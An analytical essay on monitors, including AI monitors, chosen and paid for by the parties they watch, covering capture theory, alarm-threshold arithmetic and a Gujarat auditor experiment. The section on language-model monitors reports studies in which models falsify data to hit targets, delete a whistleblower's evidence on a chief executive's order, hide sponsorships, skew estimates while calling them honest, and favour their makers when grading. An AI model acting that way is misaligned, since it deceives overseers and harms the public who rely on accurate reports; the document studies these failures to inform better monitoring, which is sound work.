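# AI monitors paid for by parties with a stake in what they find

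## Who pays for monitoring, and why it matters

Factories, fish farms, gas producers and AI companies often choose and pay for the systems that check on them. More and more of these systems are AI monitors, which use a trained model to find leaks, parasites or rule-breaking in more video, sensor data or text than people could review. The buyer usually has a stake in what the monitor finds, and that stake can influence the findings even when nobody falsifies a reading.

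Suppose a chemical plant is choosing a gas-leak detector. Cameras film the pipework, and a trained model scores each minute of video by how closely it resembles a leak. If the score passes the alarm threshold, the system reports a leak. The plant must then stop a production line, at a cost of $40,000, and notify the regulator. If a leak goes unreported, the plant loses a little gas, and the people downwind bear the rest of the harm. One vendor's detector catches 95% of leaks but raises a false alarm about once a week, which costs the plant some $2 million a year in needless stoppages. Another vendor's catches 70% and almost never raises a false alarm, and the plant's manager can choose it in good faith.

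A monitor is any person, instrument or program that reports on something another party wants to know about, and an AI monitor uses a trained model to do this. The payer buys or finances the monitor, and the monitored party is the one whose conduct or effects it reports on. Here the plant is both. A miss is a real event that goes unreported, and a false alarm is a report of an event that did not happen. Counting either requires a reference measurement, which is a count or reading that testers treat as true, such as the known rate at which an engineer deliberately releases gas.

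In the example, the plant bears the burden of false alarms, while most of the harm from misses falls on its neighbours, who have no say in the purchase. A plant that buys sensibly for its own needs therefore tends to choose a detector that misses more. A different payer could reverse this bias. A campaign group that wanted the plant closed would willingly buy a detector that goes off more easily.

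The plant has a conflict of interest whichever detector it buys. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a judgment meant to serve a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The definition comes from medicine but also works well here. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects the judgment. If it does, the result can be bias, a systematic lean in the findings, which the biased person may not notice. A reader can therefore establish the conflict from a contract, but needs to compare the findings with something else to show bias.

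People accused of a conflict of interest often say that others should judge their decisions, not their finances. The National Academies reply that many of the people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The objection is somewhat stronger for monitors because they can be tested. A tester can release gas to see whether a detector responds, but no comparable test exists for a physician's motives. However, someone has to run the test under conditions like those of ordinary operation. If no one has, outsiders can judge the monitor only by the terms of its contract.

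### Payment and the powers that come with it

Whoever pays for monitoring can influence it through four powers that usually come with paying: selecting the monitor, dismissing it, owning the data and deciding what to publish. The table shows the usual pattern under six arrangements, though a statute or contract can change any entry.

| Arrangement | Who selects the monitor | Who can dismiss it | Who owns the data | Who decides what is published |
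|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Monitored party | Monitored party | Monitored party | Monitored party, beyond what the law makes it report |
| Third party hired by the monitored party | Monitored party, sometimes from an approved list | Monitored party, by not renewing | Usually the monitored party, under the contract | Monitored party, unless a regulator requires the full results |
| Industry levy (a charge on every firm in the industry) | The regulator or trade body that spends the levy | The same body | The same body | The same body, so a trade body can hold back what a regulator might release |
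| Central pool (a common fund that pays the monitors, so that no firm pays its own) | The pool's administrator, sometimes by lot | The administrator | The administrator or the regulator | The administrator or the regulator |
| The state, from taxes | A public agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, within disclosure law |
| Outside funder, such as a foundation or campaign group | The funder | The funder | The funder or the monitor | The funder or the monitor |

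Levies and central pools overlap, because a levy can fund a pool. New Zealand's fishing-boat cameras involve a levy, and researchers in Gujarat tried paying factory auditors from a central pool.

The Atlantic herring fishery in the United States gives an idea of how far a regulator can separate the four powers from payment. A federal rule of 2020 made boat owners pay for at-sea monitors, people who sail with the crew and record the catch. The government put the cost at $710 a day, according to the appeals court opinion in Tax Notes. Before each trip, the federal fisheries agency told the operator whether to carry a monitor, as a later ruling on the National Sea Grant Law Center's site describes. The monitors also had to come from an approved company, and NOAA Fisheries' *Approval of Industry-Funded Monitoring Service Providers for the Atlantic Herring Fishery* (2022) listed four. Owners could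 still choose among those four, and could presumably switch to whichever they found easiest to deal with.

Another option is to combine funding from different sources. The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that has funded research on air pollution since 1980, typically receives balanced funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. Independent experts select, oversee and review the studies, according to the institute's *About HEI*. A carmaker that dislikes a finding can stop contributing, but the experts still select the next study.

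English water companies are at the opposite extreme, since they both pay for the monitoring and do it themselves. Since 2009 the Environment Agency has required them to test their own treated effluent and send the agency the results, according to Water UK's *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*. After incidents of misreporting, the head of Water UK, the industry's own association, told the BBC that he wanted a third-party system instead (*Water firms admit sewage monitoring damaging public trust*). In January 2026 the UK government promised to move to "open monitoring", which a minister's answer that March described as involving more automation and data that the public can see (Parallel Parliament, *Water Companies*, 2026). Three weeks later the government was still working out what the change would cost, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament. Automatic publication would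 take one of the four powers away from the companies, regardless of who buys the instruments.

### Capture and collusion

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose effort or knowledge it cannot observe. In regulation the government is the principal and the firm is the agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that the government can see the firm's costs but not how hard the managers tried to keep them down. The firm also knows its own technology better than any official does. The government can hire a supervisor to find out more, but the supervisor is a second agent with interests of its own.

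The Chicago economist George Stigler, the best-known pessimist about supervisors, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where the average rail haul was long, which is where trucks threatened railways least. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, trace the logic to the size of the groups.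 Members of a small industry organise because each has a lot at stake, while consumers don't because each has little at stake.

The usual name for this is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes his famous line as an overclaim, which seems right. Stigler allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and his truck data show only that rules can follow an industry's interests, not that they generally do.

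They also don't explain how a particular supervisor comes to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole modeled this with three parties: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. The firm knows whether its technology is low-cost or high-cost. Congress covers the firm's costs and pays it something on top. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one can put in less effort and keep the benefit, which economists call an information rent. The agency investigates and, with some fixed probability, finds proof of the firm's type. It can give the proof to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. A high-cost firm therefore doesn't care what the agency reports, but a low-cost firm has a reason to pay the agency to withhold its proof.

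Call the cheap firm's rent R. Suppose that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ covers the legal risk and the general awkwardness of paying in kind. If Congress pays the agency a reward w for producing proof, the firm has to make up that w to keep the agency quiet. Buying silence stops being worthwhile when

(1 + λ) × w ≥ R.

With invented figures of R = $100,000 and λ = 0.25, Congress must offer the agency at least $80,000 for the proof. Congress can also reduce R by reimbursing more of the costs of a firm that appears expensive, so that a cheap firm gains less by posing as one. But a truly expensive firm then has less reason to economise. The best policy in the model uses both remedies. No bribes are paid under this policy, but the public still pays for the agency's reward and the firm's slacker management. The absence of bribery is therefore poor evidence that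 the threat of collusion costs nothing.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that "bribe" here is shorthand for any favour. Laffont and Tirole thought cash was uncommon and gave more weight to later jobs with the firm, friendships, and an agency's wish for a quiet life.

The leak detector resembles the model in that the damage comes through silence, with no forged reading anywhere. In one respect its position is worse. Congress pays the agency in the model, so the firm has to slip it something on the side, and λ measures how hard that is. A plant that hires its own monitor pays it openly every month, and the hope of renewal can do the work of the bribe. λ then drops towards zero, and the reward that would keep the monitor candid rises to the full $100,000. (The software has no use for money, of course. The supervisor to worry about is the vendor that trains and adjusts it, or the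 employee who does.)

In an extension of the model, Laffont and Tirole add residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. Like the industry, these residents can benefit when the agency hides what it knows, because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output, which means less pollution. Consumers who want the truth reported have no influence, because interest groups can pay the agency only to withhold information. An outside funder with a good cause may therefore need watching as well.

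The model assumes that the firm and the agency are purely selfish, though Tirole later relaxed this assumption to allow for people who want to do the right thing. It also assumes that Congress wants only the general welfare, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. For AI monitors, the more important omission is effort. The model fixes the agency's chance of finding proof in advance, so the agency can conceal what it found but cannot choose to look less hard. A vendor can look less hard, for instance by raising the alarm threshold, and then have nothing to conceal.

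### The case for making the monitored party pay

One argument against forbidding the monitored party to pay is the polluter-pays principle, which governments first set out internationally in a 1972 OECD recommendation. According to the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), the polluter should pay for the measures that public authorities decide on to keep the environment in an acceptable state. Part of the motive was commercial, since a government that pays for its factories' clean-up gives them an advantage over foreign rivals. Some versions of the principle also make the polluter pay for the government's own measurement, surveillance and inspection. On that reading, a chemical plant should pay for its leak detector because it causes the leaks, and the price of its chemicals should include the cost of monitoring them.

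This is a good argument about who should bear the cost, but it doesn't give the plant a right to choose the detector. The plant could equally bear the cost by paying a compulsory fee into a central pool instead of contracting with a vendor.

The other, practical answer is that public budgets may not pay for any monitoring at all. The herring fishery is an example, though it does not fully support either side. Monitoring under the new rule began in July 2021. NOAA Fisheries suspended it on 1 April 2023 because the agency had no money for its own administrative share, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Industry Cost Reimbursement for Atlantic Herring Industry-Funded Monitoring* (2023). Until then, the agency had used temporary annual funds to reimburse everything the boats spent on at-sea monitors, so public money paid for the "industry-funded" programme for all 21 months.

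In July 2025, a federal court upheld the rule that herring boat owners must pay for monitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen’s Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025). By then NOAA Fisheries had no working programme for them to pay into. On 1 May 2026 the agency asked the regional fishery council to drop the requirement, citing "declining resources", according to Saving Seafood (2026). The council had earlier decided to keep it, according to E&E News' *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors*.

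Public money paid for less than two years of monitoring, as defenders of industry payment can fairly point out. But charging the boats would not have saved the programme by itself, because the agency would still have needed a budget to approve providers and pick trips, the tasks that keep the payer from influencing the monitor. Monitoring could also cut annual returns in the fishery by about 20 percent, according to the government's estimate in the Tax Notes opinion.

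If the realistic alternative is no monitoring, a monitor that the monitored party chose and paid for may well be an improvement. For example, a plant's leak detector can be useful even if it catches only 70 leaks in 100. But the improvement can disappear if the regulator takes the absence of alarms as proof that nothing is leaking and sends fewer inspectors than it would have sent to a plant with no detector.

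## How a payer's interest can enter an AI monitor without false readings

Before a plant's leak detector sends its first alarm to a regulator, someone chooses the vendor, gathers the training footage, aims the cameras and decides who checks the alarms. Any of these choices can lower the number of leaks the plant reports. The worked examples here use hypothetical figures, so they show how a mechanism works but not how common it is or how large its effect is.

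### Picking the lowest reader

Suppose seven vendors sell systems that estimate how much gas a plant releases. Each system has a lasting error that comes from how its vendor built and trained it. Across the seven systems, these errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 15%. The plant tries all seven side by side and buys the one with the lowest readings.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of seven readings is on average 1.35 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 15%, that is about 20%, so a plant that releases 100 tonnes of gas will report about 80. The plant's engineers may sincerely believe they picked the best system, for instance because its readings came closest to their own estimates.

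The size of the effect depends on how much the payer can learn before buying. If the trial adds temporary noise as large as the systems' lasting errors, the plant will sometimes fail to pick the lowest-reading system, and its choice will read only about 14% low on average. If the plant has four vendors to choose from, the number approved in the herring fishery, and the trial has no noise, its choice will read about 15% low on average. If a regulator assigns vendors at random, the average error across many plants is zero, though a single plant's system may still read high or low.

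Certification may not help much. A test that allows an error of 30% either way would pass about 95% of all systems, including most of those that plants would pick for their low readings. The trial data for the six systems that the plant turned down would reveal the selection.

### From specification to report

The table follows the leak detector through the remaining steps, with one choice at each that could favour the plant.

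| Step | A choice that could favour the payer | The record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What to detect | Count only leaks above a certain size, so that many small ones never register | The purchase specification, next to the legal definition of a leak |
| Training data | Film mostly large leaks in clear weather | An inventory of the footage by leak size, weather and site |
| Labels | Let plant staff decide which clips show a leak, and discard the disputed ones | Every labeller's answers, including those for the discarded clips |
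| Reward or loss | Make errors on quiet periods count for more than errors on leaks | The training code and its weights |
| Alarm threshold | Raise it after complaints about stoppages | A dated log of settings, with the name of whoever changed them |
| Placement | Aim the cameras at new pipework and away from old valves | A map of the camera views, laid over the sites of past leaks |
| Operating hours | Switch the system off during maintenance, when staff open the valves | The uptime log, next to the maintenance schedule |
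| Human review | Let plant staff dismiss alarms before any outsider sees them | The raw alarms, with each reviewer's decision and reason |
| Reporting | Publish monthly averages, which hide short, large releases | The time-stamped scores behind the averages |

Most of these choices can have legitimate reasons. Maintenance may well set off false alarms, and it may be hard to mount a camera near an old valve.

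Small losses at several steps also multiply. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the leaks it can see, the cameras cover 80% of the places where leaks occur, the system runs 85% of the time, and reviewers pass on 90% of the true alarms. If these shares are independent, the regulator hears of only 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 58%, of the leaks, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

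The loss is probably the hardest of these choices for outsiders to notice. It is the measure of a model's errors that training tries to minimize. Suppose the vendor makes errors on quiet periods count three times as much as errors on leaks, in order to reduce false alarms. With the standard logarithmic loss, the detector would then give a period with a 60% chance of containing a leak a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.4), or 0.33. An inspector might think an alarm threshold of 0.40 was cautious, but the detector would not raise an alarm for that period, even though a leak was more likely than not.

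### Setting the alarm threshold

Scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of events, so that 30% of the periods with a score of 0.3 contain a leak. With calibrated scores, the best threshold depends only on costs. Suppose acting on an alarm costs the plant $10,000, whether or not there is a leak, and acting in time prevents all the harm. An unreported leak does $100,000 of harm to the public. The plant's expected penalty for one is $20,000, such as a one-in-ten chance of a $200,000 fine.

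If p is the chance of a leak, acting is worthwhile when

p × (cost of an unreported leak) > $10,000.

With the public's $100,000 in the formula, the best threshold is 0.10. With the plant's $20,000, it is 0.50.

In an example with 900 periods, 600 score 0.05, 200 score 0.3 and 100 score 0.7. They contain 30 + 60 + 70 = 160 leaks.

| | Public's threshold (0.10) | Payer's threshold (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
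| Alarms | 300 | 100 |
| Leaks caught, out of 160 | 130 | 70 |
| False alarms | 170 | 30 |
| Periods classified correctly | 700 of 900 (78%) | 780 of 900 (87%) |
| Cost to the plant, with penalties | $3.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Harm to the public | $3 million | $9 million |

The plant saves $800,000 by using its own threshold instead of the public's, but the public suffers another $6 million of harm. Yet accuracy, the share of periods that the detector classifies correctly, is higher at the plant's threshold. Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, and with calibrated scores a threshold of 0.50 maximises it. A detector that never went off would be right in 740 of the 900 periods, or 82%, which is also more accurate than the detector at the public's threshold. A regulator therefore needs the misses and false alarms reported separately, at the threshold that the plant actually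 uses.

Raising the expected penalty to $100,000 would make the two thresholds equal. But if the regulator learns of leaks mainly from the detector, a plant that raises its threshold also lowers its chance of a fine.

### Learning from the payer's corrections

A vendor can retrain a detector on what staff found after each alarm. Suppose the plant's staff mark 30% of true alarms as false and never report the leaks the detector missed. They could do this without lying, because a leak may stop before anyone arrives, and a supervisor who has just halted production has little reason to keep searching.

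Leaks occurred in 60% of the periods that the old model scored at 0.6. The staff confirmed only 70% of those leaks, so the new training data show leaks in 42% of the periods (0.6 × 0.7), and the retrained model scores similar periods at 0.42. This assumes that the model learns only from the reviewed alarms and fits them well, that staff mark the false alarms correctly, and that their mistakes are spread evenly across the true ones. At a threshold of 0.50, such periods no longer raise an alarm. Since the staff review only alarms, nobody will correct the score later.

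The harm from the same careless feedback depends on the alarm threshold. In the 900 periods of the threshold example, the feedback would lower the top score from 0.7 to 0.49, so at the plant's threshold of 0.50 the retrained detector would raise no alarms and miss all 160 leaks. At the public's threshold of 0.10, it would lose no alarms, because the middle group's score would fall only from 0.3 to 0.21.

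The retrained model would even pass a calibration check if the tester used the staff's labels as the reference. The same concern applies to AI cameras that count lice on salmon farms, because the reference counts may be too low from the start. To catch the problem, someone independent of the plant has to review a sample of the dismissed alarms and the quiet periods.

### Language models that answer to an interested operator

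Some monitors use language models to judge emails, inspection reports or the work of other AI systems. The payer's interest can enter these monitors in all the ways described above, and also through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. The operator, meaning whoever deploys the model, can describe its own goals there. A camera model that only scores video has no system prompt.

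The payer's approval can also become part of the monitor's training. Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal to rate a model's answers and makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later.

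A vendor that rewarded its monitor whenever clients accepted a report would be taking a risk similar to the one OpenAI took with GPT-4o. The incentive would probably be worse, because a client might lose $10,000 over an unwelcome report, while a ChatGPT user rarely loses that much over an unwelcome answer. Client satisfaction would also be a poor test of the trained monitor, as user satisfaction was for OpenAI. But the GPT-4o episode concerned conversation, and it doesn't show how many events a monitor trained this way would miss.

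There is more evidence about system prompts. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight language models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts also included a primary objective of maximising profitability and a warning against both needless escalation and missed risks. Across 3,600 trials, this addition raised the share of judgments that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

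The fall in referrals matters most for monitoring, because it works like a higher alarm threshold. The models still acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time, but they rated it as less severe when the prompt mentioned profit. The effect ranged from more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini to roughly zero for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a follow-up with four models, an instruction about safety alone had almost no effect on acceptance, but a bare profit goal raised it by 8.3 points and an instruction to use sound business judgment raised it by 7.2. The business judgment result makes it less clear that profit is the cause, since almost any managerial goal might have a similar effect. It also means that an operator could weaken a monitor with a phrase that nobody would think to question. However, the experiment cannot show that the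 lenient judgments were wrong, because it deliberately used cases on which competent reviewers could disagree. When a hazard was unmistakable, every model escalated it under every prompt.

Having a monitor report to someone else may reduce the problem without removing it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models that advised a fictional company on whether to cut investments. The models could see that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Two sentences in the prompt stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. When income was heading just below the target instead of just above it, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the investment budget. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3%.

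The difference of 3.8 points is weak evidence for an effect of the reporting line (one-sided p = 0.065). So and Imas got a clearer result from a follow-up in which four models all reported to the chief executive and the recipient of the bonus varied. The push towards cuts was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 when it went to a colleague. A new reporting line may help a little, but even the models that reported to the auditor leaned towards the cuts that would secure the bonus. It would be safer to keep irrelevant information about who gains from a finding out of the monitor's files.

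Newer models did much better in an experiment with clearer evidence. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, assist an auditor at a fictional firm. In each case the client's accounts fell $1.1 million short of the auditors' expectation. The client gave two explanations, each accounting for $550,000, but its documents supported only one, so the correct estimate was halfway between the client's figure and the auditors'. After a model had reached that estimate, someone objected without offering new evidence.

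When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the auditor the model was assisting, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the added remark was harmless. But two smaller open-weight models lowered their estimates under pressure from the audit partner in charge of the work, Google's Gemma 4 31B in all 38 of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The GPT-6 and Claude models lowered theirs for the partner or a peer in 10 of 538 trials.

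A plant that runs its own monitor is more like the audit partner than the client, because it gives the monitor instructions. The monitor's resistance to outsiders is therefore not very reassuring. It is more encouraging that the GPT-6 and Claude models mostly resisted the partner too, at least when the pressure was for a lower figure. However, the documents in Wang's cases supported a single answer, while the profit experiment used judgment calls and older models. Either difference could explain the better result in Wang's cases, and no model was tested in both experiments to help separate the two explanations.

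### When a model goes as far as falsification

A payer can also set a performance target, such as a limit on false alarms. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs in which a model that acted honestly could miss its target. One job was to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in the database were eligible. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify and described this as correcting data errors.

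A panel of other models judged the runs, and the rate of such deliberate violations ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20 still committed them in 56% of its runs when the prompt only described the target as desirable instead of ordering the model to reach it. Newer models did not reliably behave better than their predecessors, since the rate rose in four product families and fell in five. The scenarios deliberately contained loopholes, so these rates do not estimate misconduct in ordinary use.

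*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested an extreme case with 16 models acting as monitors. Each was told to watch employees' messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages implied that the chief executive had attacked a whistleblower, and he then ordered the model to delete the whistleblower's messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. GPT-5.2 tried to summon help in all ten of its runs, while GPT-4.1 complied in all ten. The study used a single scenario with an explicit order, so it is a poor guide to subtler pressure, but it does show the danger of letting a monitor delete the records it reviews.

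### Omissions and convenient estimates

Omissions that favour the payer are harder to spot than deleted messages. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice as expensive as the other option. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

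The models rarely lied about a flight's features, but some hid unfavourable prices or failed to disclose the sponsorship, which GPT-5.1 did 89% of the time. A monitor's report could mislead in the same way, by leaving out the worst event even though every sentence is true. The comparison is imperfect because recommending a flight differs from detecting an event, and the operator had openly asked for favourable treatment.

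Users could largely prevent this by asking for the information in a different form. The follow-up *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. People who live downwind of a plant cannot prompt its monitor, but a regulator could do something similar on their behalf by requiring a table of every event above a given score.

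A model's estimate can also shift when the prompt includes the consequences of the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They requested the most accurate figure but added that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause needed an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate down from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing it as honest.

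The researchers swapped which side helped the good cause and compared the answers. On a scale from zero (no influence) to one (every answer lands on the favoured side), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. These results reflect the models' own moral preferences, which a payer may not share. But the bias was at or near its highest in a version where the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. Sparing the user embarrassment is at least closer to sparing a client a fine than helping a good cause is. A monitor that estimates emissions from patchy data has similar room to adjust its answers, so it is sensible not to tell it the legal limit.

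### Loyalty to the developer

The company that trained a model may also have an interest in its answers, whoever operates the model. Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They preregistered their plan and used other models to score how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker more favourably than the general pattern of scores would predict. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, the effects ranged from 0.148 for xAI to 0.036 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism.

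For monitoring, it matters more whether a model favours its maker when it grades someone's work. Finke and Casper found no such bias among the models that scored the answers, but those models were not told who had written them. Betley and colleagues took sets of four answers, all written by Claude Haiku 4.5, and falsely attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. They asked coding agents from both companies to pick the best answer in each set. An impartial grader would have chosen each name 25% of the time.

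On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but treated the two equally on proofs. Perceived quality may explain part of this pattern, since both agents also favoured names that suggested a more capable model. Neither agent told the user that the names had affected its choices.

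Telling the agents to read only the questions and answers, and not the column of names, removed the bias in both. Telling them more vaguely to load whatever a fair assessment required removed it in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. AI companies that check their products with their own models could hide the names in the same way, although a grader might still recognise a related model from its style.

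## Factory auditors in Gujarat, chosen and paid by the factories

The best evidence on how a payer affects a monitor's findings comes from human auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 2009 and 2010, four economists ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the researchers assigned auditors to the rest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes the design and main results. Many auditors reported false readings, which is a cruder problem than a badly aimed camera. But the experiment included an independent measurement of the truth under both arrangements, which most cases of monitoring lack.

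### An audit market with safeguards on paper

The audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. The following year the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

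The plant hired and paid the auditor, but the scheme had respectable safeguards by international standards. The board certified each audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years, though in practice these reviews were mostly a formality. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could also decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

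Plants paid so little for audits that many auditors probably never took the samples. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850 at the time), but plants paid an average of about 24,000. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Several of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back their audit work or given it up for consulting.

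### The experiment

The researchers started with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to the treatment group. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained, 233 of them in the treatment group. About nine in ten made textiles.

The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers made four changes:

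- They assigned a certified auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which they had raised for the study.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen, but not when.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

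Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at control plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' errors in the two groups. The researchers did not share the control results with the regulator, so it could not use them against the plants.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The auditors reported that 7% of control plants broke the limit, but the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network.

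The table compares the two groups. In the last four rows, each treatment figure is the control figure plus the estimated effect of the treatment.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| False compliance, water pollutants | 27 points | 11 points |
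| False compliance, air pollutants | 31 points | −3 points |
| Average gap between audit and back-check | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |

"False compliance" here is the share of audit readings within the limit minus the share of back-checks within it. The treatment cut it by about 80%. The standard deviations measure the spread of the back-check readings. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre. A gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30 for plants whose effluent gets no further treatment.

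Laziness explains some of the false readings. Auditors reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, presumably because writing down a passable number was cheaper than taking a sample. But false compliance at control plants was highest for the pollutants that the regulator cited most often, such as those in wastewater, whereas laziness would have produced the most false readings for air pollutants, which cost more to sample. Duflo and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a pollutant's share of citations went with another 0.8 points of false compliance. The treatment, under which auditors officially had nothing to gain from a plant's goodwill, reduced this to 0.6, so auditors were still more lenient on the pollutants most often cited.

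### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the treatment lowered pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. In the 2012 draft, the overall reduction was 0.17 standard deviations. J-PAL gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

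Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant was above ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Average biochemical oxygen demand fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150, which was still far too high.

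The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' behaviour, because a few heavily polluting plants account for much of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings in the 2012 draft, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.17 to 0.11 standard deviations.

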